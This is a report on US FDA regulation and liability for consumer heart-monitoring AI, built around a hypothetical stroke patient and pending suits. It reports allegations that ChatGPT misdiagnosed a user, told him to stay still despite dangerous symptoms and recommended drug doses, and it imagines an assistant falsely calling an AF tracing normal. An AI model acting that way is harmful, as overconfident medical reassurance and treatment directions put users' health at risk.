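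The FDA revised this policy on January 6, 2026, when *General Wellness* (2026) replaced the 2019 version. The main change is that, under certain conditions, a product may now estimate blood pressure or blood glucose and still count as a wellness product if its sensors don't break the skin, such as the lights on the underside of a watch. According to Mondaq's *FDA Relaxes Restrictions Over Wearables and AI Decision Making Tools*, the maker may present the numbers as information about sleep, activity or stress, but may not offer them for screening, diagnosing, monitoring or managing a disease. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* also lists heart rate variability as a permitted output, and clinical thresholds and prompts for medical management as things a maker must avoid.

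A wellness product may alert users that seeing a health professional could be helpful when a reading falls outside the usual wellness range. The message must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment, and the product must not send ongoing alerts meant to guide medical care.

This condition gives companies that want to avoid FDA review a reason to keep their warnings vague. The policy allows a message such as "Your resting pulse is higher than usual, and a health professional may be able to help." The warning "This could be AF, so contact your doctor this week and call an ambulance if you faint" is more useful, but it names a disease, so the policy would no longer cover the product.

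The FDA does not assess whether a low-risk wellness product is a device, and coverage by its general wellness policy does not show that a product is safe or effective, according to the law firm Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*. The rules for chatbots remain less clear than those for sensors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the 2026 revision only partly addressed a lack of clarity that affects both wearables and wellness chatbots.

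### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

The case that most tested the limits of the wellness category involved Blood Pressure Insights, a feature WHOOP introduced in 2025 without FDA authorisation. It gave users a daily estimate of their systolic and diastolic pressure based on heart rate and blood flow during sleep. In two calls that May and a letter on June 2, WHOOP argued that it did not intend the feature for diagnosis and that the lifestyle exclusion covered it.

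The FDA rejected both arguments on July 14, 2025, in its *Warning Letter* (2025). It considered measuring blood pressure inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and it had already regulated other blood pressure monitors as devices although their labels never mentioned diagnosis. It also pointed to WHOOP's green, yellow and orange gauge with a target range, and to the company's phrase "medical-grade health & performance insights". The FDA found that WHOOP's disclaimers did not outweigh these factors, and it cited people who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension as evidence that the disclaimers did not work.

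The FDA also considered the feature too risky for the wellness policy. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone with hypertension, who might then dismiss a high reading at the doctor's office as nerves and go without treatment. The agency gave WHOOP 15 business days to respond and mentioned seizure, injunction and fines as possible next steps.

WHOOP kept the feature. The FDA then changed its position in the January 2026 guidance, and WHOOP changed the product. According to MedTech Dive, the changes included moving the boundaries on the dial so that users would not mistake it for a clinical classification. On June 17, 2026, the FDA stated in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements for the modified feature. The decision applies only to that version and not to other WHOOP products.

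The outcome was a narrower win for WHOOP than its chief executive, Will Ahmed, suggested when he called it a "major development". The FDA decided only that it would not enforce the rules, not that the feature falls outside the definition of a device. It also did not withdraw its argument that design can outweigh a disclaimer. The policy behind the decision is guidance, which the agency can revise again. The safety concern about falsely low readings also applies to the modified feature unless its estimates have become more accurate, and there is no mention of this in the closing letter or in MedTech Dive.

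AF detection offers less room for this kind of compromise, because an AF result names a disease. WHOOP had obtained FDA clearance for the same band's ECG feature for detecting AF, and nextpit reported that the dispute did not affect that feature.

### What cleared rhythm detectors must prove and tell users

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). In September 2018 it authorised Apple's ECG app and irregular rhythm alerts through its De Novo route, which is for devices with no earlier equivalent. It created two class II categories for over-the-counter software, one for ECG software (21 CFR 870.2345) and one for software that analyses PPG signals (21 CFR 870.2790). Makers of later products can usually seek clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

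Each category has special controls, which are requirements that every product in it must meet:

| Requirement | ECG software | PPG software |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical tests under expected conditions of use | Tracings good enough to display and analyse; sensitivity, and either specificity or PPV | Performance of the detection algorithm |
| Non-clinical tests | Accuracy on recordings that experts have already classified | Ability to recognise an adequate signal |
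| Software documentation | Verification, validation, hazard analysis, and a description of the algorithm with its inputs and outputs | The same |
| Tests with users | Users can operate it from the instructions alone, interpret the result and understand when to seek care | The same |
| Information for users | System requirements, situations in which it may perform worse, a summary of the clinical tests, what it measures and how to interpret results | The same |

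Apple therefore explains "sinus rhythm" and "inconclusive" in detail partly because the law requires it. For chat assistants, the hardest duty to meet would probably be testing whether users understand the result, given how badly people used the models' advice in the Oxford experiment.

Neither regulation sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity, so the FDA decides case by case whether a detector is accurate enough, as it did with Apple's alerts. Companies also don't have to show that their detectors prevent strokes. Still, buyers can learn how these products performed, on whom they were tested, and when they are likely to fail. No chat assistant that reads tracings comes with that information.

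Both regulations also describe software that is "not intended to provide a diagnosis". The FDA still regulates these products as devices because they provide information for identifying arrhythmias. An AI company that tells users its product does not diagnose is making the same statement as the makers of cleared devices.

### Four answers from the same assistant

The FDA regulates software by function, so some of a chat assistant's functions may be medical devices while others are not. The classifications below apply the rules above to four heart questions. The FDA does not appear to have ruled on any of these questions for a general-purpose assistant.

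| What the assistant does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what AF is | Not a device | General education with no judgement about the user |
| Comments on a rise in resting heart rate and suggests more sleep | Not a device | Healthy lifestyle, with no disease involved |
| Names AF from an uploaded tracing | Device function, if the maker intends that use | Analyses a heart signal and names a disease, for a consumer |
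| Tells the user to change the dose of a heart medicine | Device function, if the maker intends that use | Directs the treatment of a disease, for a patient |

The comment on resting heart rate could fall outside the wellness policy if the assistant adds that a rise from 58 to 71 beats per minute may be an early sign of heart failure, because that links the number to a disease. If the assistant only suggests a check-up, the comment is probably still within the policy. Users are likely to ask about illness, because "Is that bad?" usually means "Am I ill?"

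Interpreting an uploaded ECG tracing is the clearest match for existing law, since cleared rhythm detectors do the same thing with the same waveform. Using a photo of the ECG changes little, because the FDA counts assessing the clinical meaning of a medical image or signal as analysis, and the photo shows the signal.

For medicines, explaining that beta blockers slow the pulse is education, but telling a particular user to halve the dose because their pulse fell to 48 is treatment. The closest FDA example to such dosing advice is the insulin calculator for patients. A wrong answer about medicines could also do more harm than in the other three cases, for example if someone with AF stopped a blood thinner and had a stroke.

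### Whether an assistant can disclaim what its users do

For the tracing and the medicine, device status depends on whether the maker intends that use. AI companies have a serious argument that they do not intend it, and OpenAI's terms disclaim any such intention. Its product also writes letters and fixes code, and people could not use it for everything else if it had to refuse every image with medical content. A doctor can work out a dose on a spreadsheet without making the spreadsheet a device, and an FDA policy on software functions and mobile apps lists general-purpose products and patient education among the things the agency does not consider devices.

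The opposing argument relies on the same regulation on intent, which counts design and distribution as evidence alongside expressions. OpenAI has built a health section that can comment on heart data unprompted, and it publicises how many people ask about health, so it almost certainly knows about this use. In the WHOOP letter, the FDA gave a disclaimer little weight compared with what the product did.

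The WHOOP precedent doesn't fit perfectly. Blood Pressure Insights was designed to produce a single output. Nobody designed ChatGPT's image reader specifically for ECGs, and its poor scores on them support that view. The dispute is therefore over whether the company has designed for ECG reading or only left it possible. A button for uploading tracings, an advertisement that showed one, a direct link to the ECGs in Apple Health or training aimed at cardiology would all strengthen the case that the software is a device. An assistant that declined to name a rhythm, and explained how to send the tracing to a doctor, would weaken that case. A company's knowledge that people upload tracings is the hardest fact to weigh, because the regulation allows the FDA to consider it but does not make it decisive.

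For now, a watch's rhythm detector has to meet the special controls, while general assistants, which are far worse at finding AF, do not. Whether the companies should pay for resulting harm is a separate question for the courts.

### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for public comment on 26 questions about medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency did not address whether it has legal authority for the ideas in the paper.

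The paper's central idea is a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions: information that directs no action, information that directs an action, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

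Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, although the software only provides information. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin also ranks high, and advice to change a heart medicine would presumably rank close to it.

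Several of the FDA's points would affect consumer heart questions:

- Advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should", according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less so.
- Software for patients may rank as riskier than software for professionals, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer.
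- Functions that process signals may rank higher too, even if they direct no action, because users often can't check the result.
- A long conversation can drift from information to instructions, so the FDA is considering judging the risk over realistic conversations and not single replies.
- Sending too many people for care counts as harm alongside sending too few.

At least two of these factors would count against an assistant that reads a consumer's ECG, because it processes a signal and does so for a patient.

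### Testing software as if it were a trainee doctor

The FDA proposes to model testing before sale on the way doctors qualify. Just as an examiner cannot test a doctor on every patient they may meet, a company cannot test every question a user may type, so it would benchmark a set of skills and then confirm the results in realistic use. It would test the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards, rather than only the underlying model.

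Innolitics lists ten skills, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended task, admitting uncertainty, asking for missing information, handling measurements, and answering reliably when someone rewords a question. Chat assistants have done badly on several of these with heart questions. The FDA names five methods of confirmation: running the software on past patients' data, using it silently alongside normal care, testing it in sessions with trained actors, having a clinician review real cases, and running a prospective study, which it does not expect every product to need.

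The agency also asked how large the studies should be. To show with 95% confidence that its assistant finds at least 90% of AF cases, a company would need to test it on at least 29 AF tracings, even if it made no mistakes. This is because an assistant with a sensitivity of exactly 90% would get all 29 right less than 5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 29 is 0.047). The Göttingen test had nine AF cases, so even a perfect score could show only that sensitivity is above about 72%, with the same confidence. Each further skill, patient group or type of recording needs its own cases, so a broad assistant would need far more evidence than a detector with one task.

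In the proposal, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for stronger monitoring after sale, such as repeated benchmarks, clinicians' reviews of sampled answers and checks for declining performance. Innolitics, which advises device companies, strongly favours this approach and argues that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. Lenz (2026) is more cautious in *Regulating a Moving Target*. She notes that FDA guidance has allowed a similar approach for other devices, but says that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use it. She adds that the proposed controls after sale may need new legal authority.

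Monitoring can also miss rare, dangerous errors. If one answer in 1,000 wrongly tells someone with an emergency to stay at home, a review of 300 random answers has only a 26% chance of including such a case. Reviewers would need to check about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance. At that rate, a service that had given a million answers would have made the error about 1,000 times.

### Files on the underlying models

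Many health products run on a model from another company, which may change the model without asking the product's maker. The FDA suggests that model developers could submit a confidential "Foundation Model Device Master File", which makers of medical products could refer to in their own applications. Hall Render says the file could include the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients, and commitments about updates. Filing would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any medical use. The product's maker would still have to prove that its device works.

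Commitments about updates may be the most valuable part, because the models change often. But developers have little reason to take part, as the FDA recognised when it asked what would make the files useful. For a company such as OpenAI, which both develops the model and sells the consumer product, the file would add nothing unless the FDA first treated some function of that product as a device.

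Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised a device with generative AI. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that it had not, although it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI component. Innolitics counts UpDoc, cleared on December 23, 2025, as a device with a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision. The sources may be using different definitions, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. Heart software could use the same design, with a cleared rhythm detector analysing the tracing and a language model explaining the result.

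### What the paper leaves undecided

The FDA's discussion paper addresses software that is already a device, so it does not change the status of general assistants. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies device status as the threshold issue for many developers. It adds that the FDA does not explain how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper uses ideas from the agency's decision support policy, such as whether a user can check an answer, without changing that policy.

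More than 500 comments had arrived when the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society published *GenAI*, and they gave conflicting advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to decide first whether each function is a device, without treating the use of generative AI as decisive. It supports the grid but wants objective criteria with worked examples, and it prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency".

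The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It argues that risk depends on whether there are adequate safeguards between the output and a clinical decision, so information that a patient takes to a later appointment is less risky than advice to change a medicine immediately. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't always favor chat assistants. When someone with palpitations asks late at night whether to wait until morning, no clinician reviews the answer before the person decides, so the answer would be risky under the Chamber's own test.

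Organisations of healthcare providers want developers to take more of the responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups told the FDA that developers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. That argument is even stronger for consumer products, where no doctor is present to catch a mistake. The AMA, which represents American doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and still supports innovation.

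Comments closed on October 19, 2026. The next day, American and British regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The FDA does not appear to have issued draft guidance since then, and it may not do so soon. Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but did not issue the main guidance documents until years later.

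## Who can be held liable for a wrong answer in the United States

The FDA regulates what companies may sell as a medical device, but it doesn't compensate people harmed by a product, who usually have to sue. Congress has passed no law on wrong medical answers from chat assistants, so courts apply older rules about carelessness, defective products and misleading sales. No court appears to have ruled on a chat assistant's reading of a heart signal, so an invented case is the easiest way to show what a claim would need.

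Martin is 58 and has high blood pressure and diabetes. One evening his watch records an ECG and labels it "inconclusive". He uploads a picture of the tracing to a chat assistant, which replies that it looks normal. He then tries a heart-health app, which a small developer built on a model from the chat assistant's company, and gets the same answer. Two weeks later he sees his doctor about a sore knee. The clinic's software shows the doctor an AI-written summary of Martin's health data, which includes the line "recent watch ECG normal", and the doctor doesn't open the tracing. A month after the upload, Martin has a stroke. A cardiologist reviews the old tracing and sees AF.

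Martin could sue the assistant's provider, the watch maker, the app developer and the doctor. This section is written as if California law applies, because many of the private suits against OpenAI are there, but other states differ on several points.

### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | What Martin must prove | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed him a duty of care and fell short of it, which caused his injury | Showing what a careful company would have done |
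| Design defect | The product's design was unsafe and caused his injury, even if nobody was careless | Showing that the assistant is a product |
| Failure to warn | The defendant knew or should have known of a risk, and an adequate warning would have prevented the injury | Showing that he would have acted on the warning |
| Consumer protection | The company misled its customers or treated them unfairly | Showing that he lost money to the company |

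Courts sometimes explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose people upload a million ECG pictures a year to an assistant, and 20,000 show AF. If the assistant misses 90% of these, about the rate of the best assistants in the Göttingen test, it misses 18,000. If one miss in 1,000 leads to a stroke that treatment would have prevented, the result is 18 strokes, or $18 million in losses at $1 million each. The company could have had the assistant decline to name a rhythm and explain how to send the tracing to a doctor. On these invented figures, the company was careless to leave out that precaution if it would have cost less than $18 million, including the value of the readings users would have lost, which is small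 because the readings are little better than guesses.

If the provider were OpenAI, Martin's lawyers would also point to its ban on analysing ECG waveforms with ChatGPT for Healthcare. A jury might well ask why the company warned clinicians but not Martin.

In a design defect case, a California jury can find a product defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Under the second test, once Martin shows that the design caused his injury, the company has to prove that the benefits are greater, which is a big advantage for someone who can't see inside the model.

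The consumer protection claim is probably the weakest. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private person can sue only after losing money or property, and can recover what they paid but not damages for a stroke. If Martin used the free version of the assistant, he paid nothing. He has a better claim over the app if he bought it because it was advertised as able to read ECGs.

### Whether the answer is a product, a service or speech

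The strongest claims in the table apply mainly to products. A doctor's advice is a service, so a patient has to prove that the doctor was careless, not just wrong. If the assistant's answer is speech, the First Amendment may block some claims. George Mason University (2026) notes in slides on chatbot liability that calling a chatbot a product would subject it to a body of law that some consider "highly punitive".

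Older cases treat books differently from technical tools. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California rejected a claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten the wrong ones and needed liver transplants. The judges held that product liability law covers physical things, not the ideas in a book. They distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass. They added that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

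The provider would compare the assistant's answer to the encyclopedia, and Martin would compare it to the chart. Martin's comparison seems better for the sentence "your tracing looks normal", because he supplied a measurement and the software interpreted it. His comparison would be much weaker if he had asked what AF is. But the chart's maker designed it for navigation, and the provider can argue that it never designed its assistant to read ECGs.

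The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the company asked Judge Anne Conway, in a federal court in Florida, to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was protected speech, like the dialogue of a video game character. On May 21, 2025, she refused, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death*. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, however.

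Conway allowed the product claims to go ahead only where they concerned defects in the app, not ideas or expressions within it. Martin's case is hard to classify because the wrong reading is an expression, but an image reader that can't recognise AF and a reply that doesn't disclose this look like software defects. Mondaq describes the question of whether the chatbot was a product as still open, which is fair because Conway was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and the parties settled before she reached the merits. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that Character.AI and Google settled with five families in January. A Florida federal trial judge's opinion also doesn't bind California's courts.

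Free-speech advocates think Conway was wrong. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises her First Amendment analysis as cursory and argues that courts have dismissed similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that a program that answers in words is engaging in speech. They may win on appeal in a later case, but this would hurt Martin less than it might seem, because a doctor's advice is speech too, and the First Amendment has never stopped patients from suing over negligent advice. The harder question is whether a company that gives personal medical answers is in the position of a doctor or a publisher.

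### Whether Section 230 protects the provider

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. A court may not treat an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

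If Martin had found the false reassurance in a forum post, the forum's owner would almost certainly be immune. But the company's model generated his answer on the company's own servers, so the company seems at least partly responsible for creating it. The company could reply that a model only rearranges text that other people wrote. That argument fits a search summary that closely follows a web page, but it doesn't fit the answer about Martin's tracing, because nobody had written about that tracing.

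The app developer has a better argument against liability. It could claim that it only passed on information produced by another company's model. But the developer wrote the instructions the model followed and sold the result as its own service, which probably makes it responsible "in part" for the answer.

No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers answers that a model writes. ArentFox Schiff lists Section 230 among the defences that Conway rejected in *Garcia*, but the motion she ruled on relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230. Plaintiffs therefore also draw on cases about social media. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a California judge again refused to apply the immunity to claims that the platforms' design harmed young users, and sent three cases to trial. Mondaq explains that plaintiffs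 now make the same argument about chatbots' design, including their memory and humanlike manner. Martin doesn't need that argument if Section 230 doesn't cover the answer itself.

### Whether a correct answer would have prevented the stroke

Even if the answer was clearly wrong, Martin must also show that he would more likely than not have avoided the stroke if the assistant had answered properly. Avoiding it would have required a chain of events. The percentages below are invented.

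| Step | Usual case | If Martin cancelled a doctor's appointment because of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| He would have seen a doctor in time | 80% | 95% |
| The doctor would have confirmed AF and started a blood thinner before the stroke | 75% | 85% |
| The drug would have prevented this stroke | 65% | 65% |
| All three | 39% | 52% |

In the usual case, each step is more likely than not, but all the steps together are not. Juries seldom multiply percentages like this and instead weigh expert testimony, but a good defence lawyer would still attack each step separately. If Martin had texted his wife, "AI says it's fine, cancelling Thursday", that message could help his case more than any study of the assistant's accuracy.

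Martin's other illnesses matter because American guidelines recommend blood thinners for a man with AF if he has at least two risk points, and high blood pressure and diabetes each count as one. An otherwise healthy 58-year-old man with AF has none, so his doctor would probably not have prescribed the drug and a correct answer would have changed little. The same mistake could therefore lead to millions of dollars in damages for one user and none for another. The defence would also look for another cause of the stroke, such as a narrowed neck artery, which is common in people with diabetes.

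Some states relax the rule in malpractice cases. In Massachusetts, a patient whose doctor carelessly reduced his chance of a good outcome can recover damages for the lost chance, even if that chance was below 50% to begin with. California's courts have rejected that approach, and it is unclear whether any state would extend it from doctors to software.

Martin also needs evidence of what the assistant told him. The assistant may give a different answer if he uploads the picture again, as repeated tests on the same ECGs showed, and the company may have retired the model by the time of the trial. He should save the conversation, the uploaded picture and the original recording on his watch. His lawyers could ask the court to order the company to hand over its test results, because a design claim would probably depend on how the model performed on thousands of tracings, of which his would be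 only one.

### What disclaimers and the user's own choices change

If the assistant is a product, the "sole risk" clause and the liability cap in OpenAI's terms would probably not defeat an injury claim, because courts generally don't let sellers use contracts to avoid liability for injuries from defective products.

If the assistant is a service, the terms have more force, but California still limits them. A company can't use a contract to excuse its own fraud or deliberate harm. In 1963 the state's supreme court also refused to let a hospital make a patient sign away the right to sue for negligence, because the public needs hospitals and patients have little power to bargain. Martin would argue that a company that invites hundreds of millions of people to ask about their health is similar. The company would reply that nobody needs a chatbot as urgently as a hospital, and that he could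 have asked a doctor. Consumer terms may also require private arbitration, which could keep the case from a jury.

Warnings also bear on whether the company acted reasonably. A statement beside the answer that the assistant can't reliably detect AF in pictures would be a strong defence to the failure-to-warn claim. "AI can make mistakes" would be a weaker one, because it doesn't specify which mistake to expect and would appear below an answer that described Martin's tracing as normal. California, unlike some states, doesn't presume that a user would have followed an adequate warning, so Martin would have to prove that he would have. The experiments on general disclaimers give the company some basis for arguing that he would have ignored one.

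The company would also blame Martin. He had an unexplained result and two conditions that raise the risk of stroke, and he didn't mention the result to the doctor he saw two weeks later. A jury can weigh this against how convincing the answer was. If it set his losses at $2 million and assigned 50% of the fault to the assistant's provider, 20% to the doctor, 10% to the app developer and 20% to Martin, he would recover $1.6 million in California. He would recover the same amount in most states, but in many of them a plaintiff who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, even a small share of fault can defeat a negligence claim entirely.

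### The watch maker and FDA clearance

The watch labelled Martin's tracing "inconclusive", which was unhelpful but not false. To show a design defect, he could cite evidence that cardiologists can interpret most tracings that consumer devices leave unclassified, and that other software leaves far fewer unclassified. The maker could answer that a detector that had to classify every tracing would mislabel more healthy people. It could add that its instructions tell users who feel unwell to talk to a doctor whatever the result, and that the assistant's reassurance caused the harm. Martin would have a much stronger claim if the watch had labelled the tracing "sinus rhythm".

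The maker may also have a defence called pre-emption, because the FDA authorised its software. Federal law forbids states to impose requirements on a medical device that differ from the federal ones or add to them, and a jury's verdict can count as a state requirement. How far this defence protects the maker depends on the kind of review the device went through, and the Supreme Court has ruled on two kinds.

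In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued over a pacemaker with a faulty wire. The FDA had cleared it as substantially equivalent to an older device, a review that took about 20 hours on average. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed, largely because the FDA had compared the device with an earlier one and had not set specific safety requirements for it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a man sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the full review for high-risk devices, which took about 1,200 hours on average. The Court held that federal law blocked his claims because a jury would in effect be second-guessing a design that the FDA had approved in detail. Patients can still sue if the maker of an approved device violated the FDA's requirements.

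Apple's ECG app went through the De Novo route, which the Supreme Court has not considered. The FDA assesses whether such a device is safe and effective and sets special controls for the category, so a maker can argue that the case resembles *Riegel*. But the content of those controls weakens the argument. In 1997, a federal appeals court in California ruled that FDA rules on tampon warnings blocked a claim that the warnings were inadequate, because the rules specified what information about toxic shock the label had to include. The controls for ECG software require testing and disclosure but set no minimum sensitivity, so a verdict that a detector missed too much AF would not clearly contradict them. Makers of later watches that went through ordinary clearance have a weaker defence, although the same special controls apply to them.

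FDA authorisation can help the maker even where it doesn't block a claim, because a jury may take the review as evidence of care. The assistant's provider doesn't have this defence, since the FDA doesn't appear to have reviewed any general-purpose assistant. Martin might argue that the provider was selling an unauthorised medical device. But only the government can enforce the federal device statute directly, and courts disagree about how far a private plaintiff can use a violation to prove negligence.

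### The app built on the model

The app developer is in some ways the easiest party to hold liable. It can't claim to sell a general-purpose tool, because it sold a heart app. It also chose a model, wrote instructions for it and offered the result to people worried about their hearts. A careful developer would have tested the app on tracings with known rhythms, and even a test on a few dozen AF cases would have revealed a problem as large as the one in the Göttingen study.

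The app developer may also be the defendant least able to pay. In California, an injured person can collect all damages for medical bills and lost earnings from any defendant at fault, but each defendant owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Suppose $1.2 million of Martin's $2 million is for bills and earnings and $800,000 is for pain and suffering. If the app developer is bankrupt, the other defendants have to cover its 10% share of the bills and earnings, $120,000, but Martin loses its $80,000 share of the damages for pain and suffering.

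Whether the model's supplier is also liable for the app depends partly on how closely it worked with the app's developer. A company that makes a sound component is usually not liable for a badly designed product that contains it, unless the company took a substantial part in fitting the component into the product. In *Garcia*, Conway kept Google in the case for a similar reason. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she found support for the theory that Google had "substantially participated" in integrating its models into Character.AI, although Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app. A supplier that only sells access to its model has a better defence than one that helps a developer build a heart feature. But the component itself isn't sound if the supplier sells the model as able to interpret medical images and it can't read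 ECGs.

### The doctor who read the summary

Martin would have to show that his doctor did less than a reasonably careful family doctor would have done. Both sides would call other doctors as experts. The defence would stress that he came in about his knee and mentioned no heart symptoms. Martin's expert might testify that the doctor should have looked at a recent ECG from a man with diabetes and high blood pressure, since guidelines require a physician to review a watch tracing before anyone diagnoses AF from it. If he was in AF that day, taking his pulse might have revealed it.

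Doctors generally can't avoid liability by blaming the software, because liability depends on what they did with it. ArentFox Schiff warns that clinicians who "rubber stamp" AI assessments risk negligence claims, and that an institution that authorises an AI tool takes on a duty to supervise it. Martin could therefore also sue the clinic for installing software that turned a chatbot's guess into a line in a medical summary.

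An Alabama case shows how a developer can leave doctors with the legal risk. In 2015 Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic for heart screening after his father died of an inherited heart defect. The clinic used a screening programme and software from HeartWise. Sampson later died. According to Justia, his widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and two doctors, and appealed to the state's supreme court after a judge ruled for all of them without a trial. Bettelheim (2026) explains in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors.

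That defence depends on a doctor making the final decision. When Martin asked the assistant about his tracing at home, he was the only one there to make that decision. OpenAI says its health feature supports medical care and doesn't replace it, but that position depends on a clinician being involved, and for many users none is. The defence may still work for the company that sold the clinic its summary tool.

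### Pending suits over medical advice

The closest real case to Martin's is *Winters v. OpenAI*, which Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, filed in San Francisco in July 2026. It concerns a clot in the lungs, not an arrhythmia. The allegations below come from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), and no court has tested them.

Winters alleges that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control heart rate and blood pressure, and drew up a recovery plan. When he described dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, it allegedly advised him to stay in his recliner and not to consider the condition serious until he had had 8 to 10 more episodes. On July 13, 2025, hours after ChatGPT had called tenderness in his groin "not something dangerous", he developed palpitations and breathlessness and called 911. Doctors found clots in both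 lungs and, he alleges, told him that lying still had probably caused them. He also alleges that ChatGPT gave fewer disclaimers as the conversations grew longer.

Winters' causation argument is stronger than Martin's in one respect, because he alleges that the advice itself caused his illness, while Martin can allege only that the answer delayed treatment for a condition he already had. But OpenAI can use parts of Winters' own account in its defence. He says that ChatGPT told him in October 2024 to consult a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh, and that family members later urged him to seek care. A jury would have to decide whether ignoring his family was his own fault or, as he alleges, a result of the chatbot's influence.

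Winters makes eight claims, according to ArentFox Schiff, including defective design, failure to warn and the unauthorised practice of medicine. He wants damages, a pause of ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it, and built-in refusals of requests for diagnosis and treatment. OpenAI responded that "ChatGPT is not a doctor", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. The company also argued that treating chatbots as the full explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue.

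Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes an earlier suit by the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose. They allege that ChatGPT recommended drugs and doses to him and so practised medicine without a licence. Çıtak (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that Nelson had used an earlier version and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. Martin should expect to face the argument about the earlier version too, though it may not help much in court, since the question is whether the product was defective when Nelson used it.

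The rulings that matter most to Martin may come from cases unrelated to the heart. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits, mostly about delusions and suicide, and Winters' case has since joined them. Those cases are likely to raise the question of whether ChatGPT is a product. In April a federal judge in San Francisco refused to pause a separate wrongful death suit while a related state case went on, according to the Daily Journal (2026). That ruling was procedural and did not settle any question of liability.

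On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and helps people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, that it has protections many rivals lack, and that it wants policies that apply to the whole industry. The claims in these suits, and in one Florida filed in June, remain allegations.

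The states are relying on consumer protection laws, which usually let them seek penalties and a court order without proving, as Martin must, that a particular answer caused a particular person's injury. But the penalties normally go to the state, so Martin would still need his own suit. He might benefit if the states obtain internal documents about how the company tested medical answers.

### State laws on chatbots posing as clinicians, and federal bills

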